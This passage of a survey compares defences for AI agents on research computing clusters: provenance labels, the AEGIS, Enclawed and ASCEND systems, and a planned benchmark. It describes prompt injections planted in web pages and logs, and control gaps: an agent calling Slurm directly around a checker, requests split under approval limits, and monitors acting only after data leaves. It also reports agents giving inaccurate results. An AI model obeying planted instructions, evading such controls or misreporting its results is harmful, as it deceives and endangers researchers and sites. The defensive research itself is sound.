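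Giving each task a separate identity would also help sites control the load on shared storage. Zheng and colleagues note that sites struggle to limit how fast agents search it, because each command runs in a new process and one user may run several agents. A site could apply the limit to each task identity instead. But a hijacked agent keeps its identity, so the site could tell from the identity which agent acted, but not why.

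### Labels on text

Both Li and Zheng and colleagues propose tracking where text came from. The harness would label the researcher's request as the user's, and label log contents, web pages, tool results and other agents' messages by their source. The labels would stay with the text when it entered the model's context, the material the model reads before choosing an action. When the agent proposed an action, the system would check which sources had influenced the proposal.

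Zheng and colleagues suggest that fetched text alone should not be able to authorise a privileged action, such as changing file permissions. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to open the project directory to every user, and the agent proposes the command. Neither the researcher's request nor the permit authorises it, so the system blocks the command or asks the researcher. This works even if the model treated the web page's instruction as legitimate.

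It is hard to determine what influenced an agent's action, because once the model has read a log, any later action may depend on it. A strict system would mark everything the agent did afterwards as untrusted, including the corrected test job the researcher wanted. Zheng and colleagues' rule avoids some of this because it requires only that the authority for an action come from a source other than the log. In the sample permit, the researcher has already authorised short test jobs, so the agent may submit one even if the log prompted it to. However, the rule cannot distinguish a useful test prompted by the log from a harmful one.

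Labels can also get lost. An agent may summarise a web page in a notes file, which its next session reads as the project's own text. A harness that condenses a long conversation may merge the user's words with those of a log. Scripts copy text between files, and ordinary filesystems do not copy the labels with it. Treating every unlabelled file as untrusted would be safer, but it would cover most of a research project. Neither Li nor Zheng and colleagues test labelling on a cluster, and Li leaves open whether methods developed for web and business agents will work for scheduler and file operations.

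### Three systems from 2026

Three recent systems enforce parts of such a permit at different points. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, which monitors an agent's processes on compute nodes. Li also wrote the comparison of controls. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes Enclawed, a company's system that checks jobs before launch and supervises them as they run. ASCEND, from North Carolina State and Duke universities, checks a job request before it reaches the scheduler.

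| | AEGIS | Enclawed | ASCEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement point | A monitor on each compute node and a central verifier that acts through Slurm | A check on the agent's shell tool and a supervisor around each process of a parallel job | A submission tool that the agent can choose to use |
| Permit fields it can check | Paths, destinations, data volume, programs and running time | Programs, scheduler actions, job size and total node-hours | Job size, output paths and node-hours per request |
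| What the site must trust | The kernel, the monitor, the verifier and Slurm's control software | The policy, most of the coordinating machines and, if a host is compromised, its hardware signing device | The agent to use the tool, and policy files the researcher can edit |
| Test conditions | Live attacks on one node, plus scripted studies | Live attacks on one 16-core machine | An offline test of the checker, without an agent |
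| What a site would change | Install the monitor on every node, run the verifier and let it control jobs and credentials | Add wrappers around the launch commands and, for full protection, a signing device on each machine | Nothing for optional use; close other submission routes to make it compulsory |

AEGIS starts from a profile of what the task may do. A user can write the profile, choose a template or let a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's Slurm job, so an attacker cannot substitute a looser one. The monitor records which files the agent's processes open, which programs they start and where they connect. It sends a signed summary to the verifier every second, and the verifier checks the summary against the profile. Depending on the violation, AEGIS slows the job, removes its access to shared storage, suspends it, or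 ends it and revokes the credentials. The verifier also raises an alert when one agent reads a file that another has just written.

AEGIS may not cover an agent running on a login node, because the profile belongs to a Slurm job. A site might have to require agents to run inside jobs, as Clemson does.

In the live tests, AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each, with a median delay of about half a second. By then, the attacks had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes. These amounts were small because the test attacks tried to send little data. A one-gigabit connection can carry about 60 megabytes in half a second, and some SSH keys are smaller than 519 bytes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS responds to a violation after it has begun.

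The scripted study also shows that a permit needs to restrict more than file paths. A profile that restricted only paths detected none of the four attacks. Removing any one of four specialised checks, such as the limit on data volume, let one attack through. One of those checks, a search for known injection patterns, is off by default.

AEGIS raised no false alerts during 42 legitimate actions, but a test that small could easily miss a false-alert rate of a few percent. At the median pace of Harvard's agents, one false alert per 100 calls would mean about 17 false alerts in eight hours, and AEGIS can suspend a job when an alert is serious. Its overhead seems acceptable. The verifier used less than 0.06% of processor time, though the monitor made a test that only opened files 24% slower.

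Enclawed's launch gate follows a policy that can list permitted programs, partitions and accounts, and cap a job's size and running time and the agent's total node-hours. After a parallel job starts, each process has a supervisor that needs a short-lived lease from a group of coordinating machines. The supervisor pauses the process if the lease runs out and kills it if the machine's signing device reports tampering. The coordinators must agree on each lease, so one compromised coordinator cannot grant it alone.

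The gate blocked all 24 planted launches and allowed all 108 legitimate ones, but the test was narrow. The policy allowed one simulation program on a single process. The legitimate launches were all single-process jobs, while the planted orders asked for 64 processes or a Slurm job, which the policy plainly prohibited. The result shows that the gate reliably applies a clear rule, even when the model has accepted the planted orders, but the test did not measure how often the gate would refuse the more varied commands of ordinary research.

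In the same test, agents reported many wrong answers from jobs they were permitted to run. In the most successful run, 15 of 16 agents simulated the temperature assigned to them, but only five reported a pressure within 1% of the value in their own logs. The agents used a small model with eight billion parameters, so stronger models would probably do better. Metere still advises sites to recompute important results from the program's output instead of relying on the agent's report.

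Supervision did not measurably slow a 16-process simulation, but it added about three seconds to each job's start-up. That delay is negligible for a long job, but Zheng and colleagues found that 32.7% of agents' jobs at Harvard finished within a minute, and it would add at least 5% to the running time of those. The supervisor runs under the job's own account, so it is easy to install without an administrator, but software in the job can also stop it. Metere's company, which sells the signing devices, has not yet tested the system across several nodes.

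ASCEND lets the researcher choose Claude Code or Codex, but the paper's examples all used Claude Code, running on a laptop. ASCEND's submission tool, hpcrun, takes a request with defined fields, such as the number of GPUs and the time limit, and checks it against site rules. In the offline test, hpcrun rejected 29 of 30 prohibited requests and held the other for a person to decide, because it asked for 10 node-hours and the limit for automatic approval was 8. It also rejected three of 14 legitimate requests because a comment or documentation file mentioned a forbidden action to warn against it.

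Liu and colleagues state that the agent does not have to use hpcrun. It can still call Slurm directly, and it did so in all four of the paper's scientific cases. The approval limit also applies to each request separately, so several smaller requests could together exceed it. Even if a site accepted jobs only through hpcrun, the programs in those jobs would run with the researcher's full permissions.

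In another test, Liu and colleagues compared ASCEND with an ordinary agent that had the same site documentation. Both prepared all ten job submissions correctly. Good documentation alone may therefore prevent many accidental errors, and a checker is more useful for stopping requests that an agent should not make.

None of the three systems enforces the whole sample permit. A research group could approximate it today with a container that mounts only the permitted paths, a Slurm cap on GPU-minutes, a proxy that allows only a short list of destinations, and a key that expires that evening. Setting this up for each task would be tedious, so it is most practical for tasks the group repeats often.

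### TaskBound

The three systems' results are hard to compare because each team wrote its own tests. Li plans to address this with the TaskBound benchmark, which would run different agents and defences through the same cluster scenarios. Each scenario combines a user's task, an explicit policy and a deterministic check, which is a program that always gives the same result for the same records. For the failed simulation, the task might be to find the cause, the policy might exclude project B, and the check might search the file-access records for any read of B's data. Like AgentDojo, TaskBound would also measure whether the agent finished the task.

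A deterministic check can still favour one system. Liu and colleagues' first automatic grader passed all ten of ASCEND's submissions but only six of the ordinary agent's. The grader had trouble following file paths that shell scripts built from variables, whereas ASCEND wrote its paths out in full. The difference disappeared once they corrected the grader.

In July 2026, Li described TaskBound as under development, and no results seem to have appeared since. Metere published a benchmark of 15 scenarios, but 12 of them concern infrastructure that most other systems lack, such as Enclawed's coordinating machines. *TraceGrant* (2026) evaluates a task contract with checks before, during and after a run, but on general agent benchmarks rather than on a cluster.

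### When the task cannot be defined in advance

The most serious objection to permits is that exploratory research often has no fixed scope. Zheng and colleagues describe agents that receive a broad goal and use each result to decide which code to inspect, which jobs to run and what evidence to collect. A permit narrow enough to stop a hijack might also block steps that would lead to a discovery, and one broad enough to allow those steps might also allow the hijack. Li lists this as an open question, along with how much security depends on how the user defines the task.

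A permit can limit an agent to one project's data and a set amount of computing time, while letting it try any analysis within those limits. A researcher exploring an unfamiliar dataset may not know which analysis will work, but usually knows which project the data belong to and how much computing time the question is worth. This approach seems convincing for most work inside one project, but less so when the aim is to find connections between projects.

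A permit can also be expanded during the work, as it was when the agent needed project B's table. But each addition requires another approval, which brings back the problems of approval prompts. People grant too many requests, and an agent working overnight has to wait for an answer. Expanding a permit on request therefore works better for an occasional unexpected need than for work that keeps changing direction.

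Software could help draft the permit. Enclawed can record what it would have refused without blocking anything, so a group could observe a few weeks of normal work before setting limits. Somebody would have to review the records, since they may include mistakes that the permit should prevent. AEGIS can derive a profile from a task description, but a description like "explore this dataset" provides little detail, and Li and colleagues recommend human review where security matters most. The profile should also be complete before the agent reads any outside material, because text planted in that material could otherwise influence the agent's limits.

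For open-ended work, a reasonable compromise is to let the agent choose its analyses but firmly limit its spending, the network destinations it can reach and its access to other projects' confidential data. The agent could still waste its budget or damage its working copy, but the researcher sets the budget in advance and can restore the copy.
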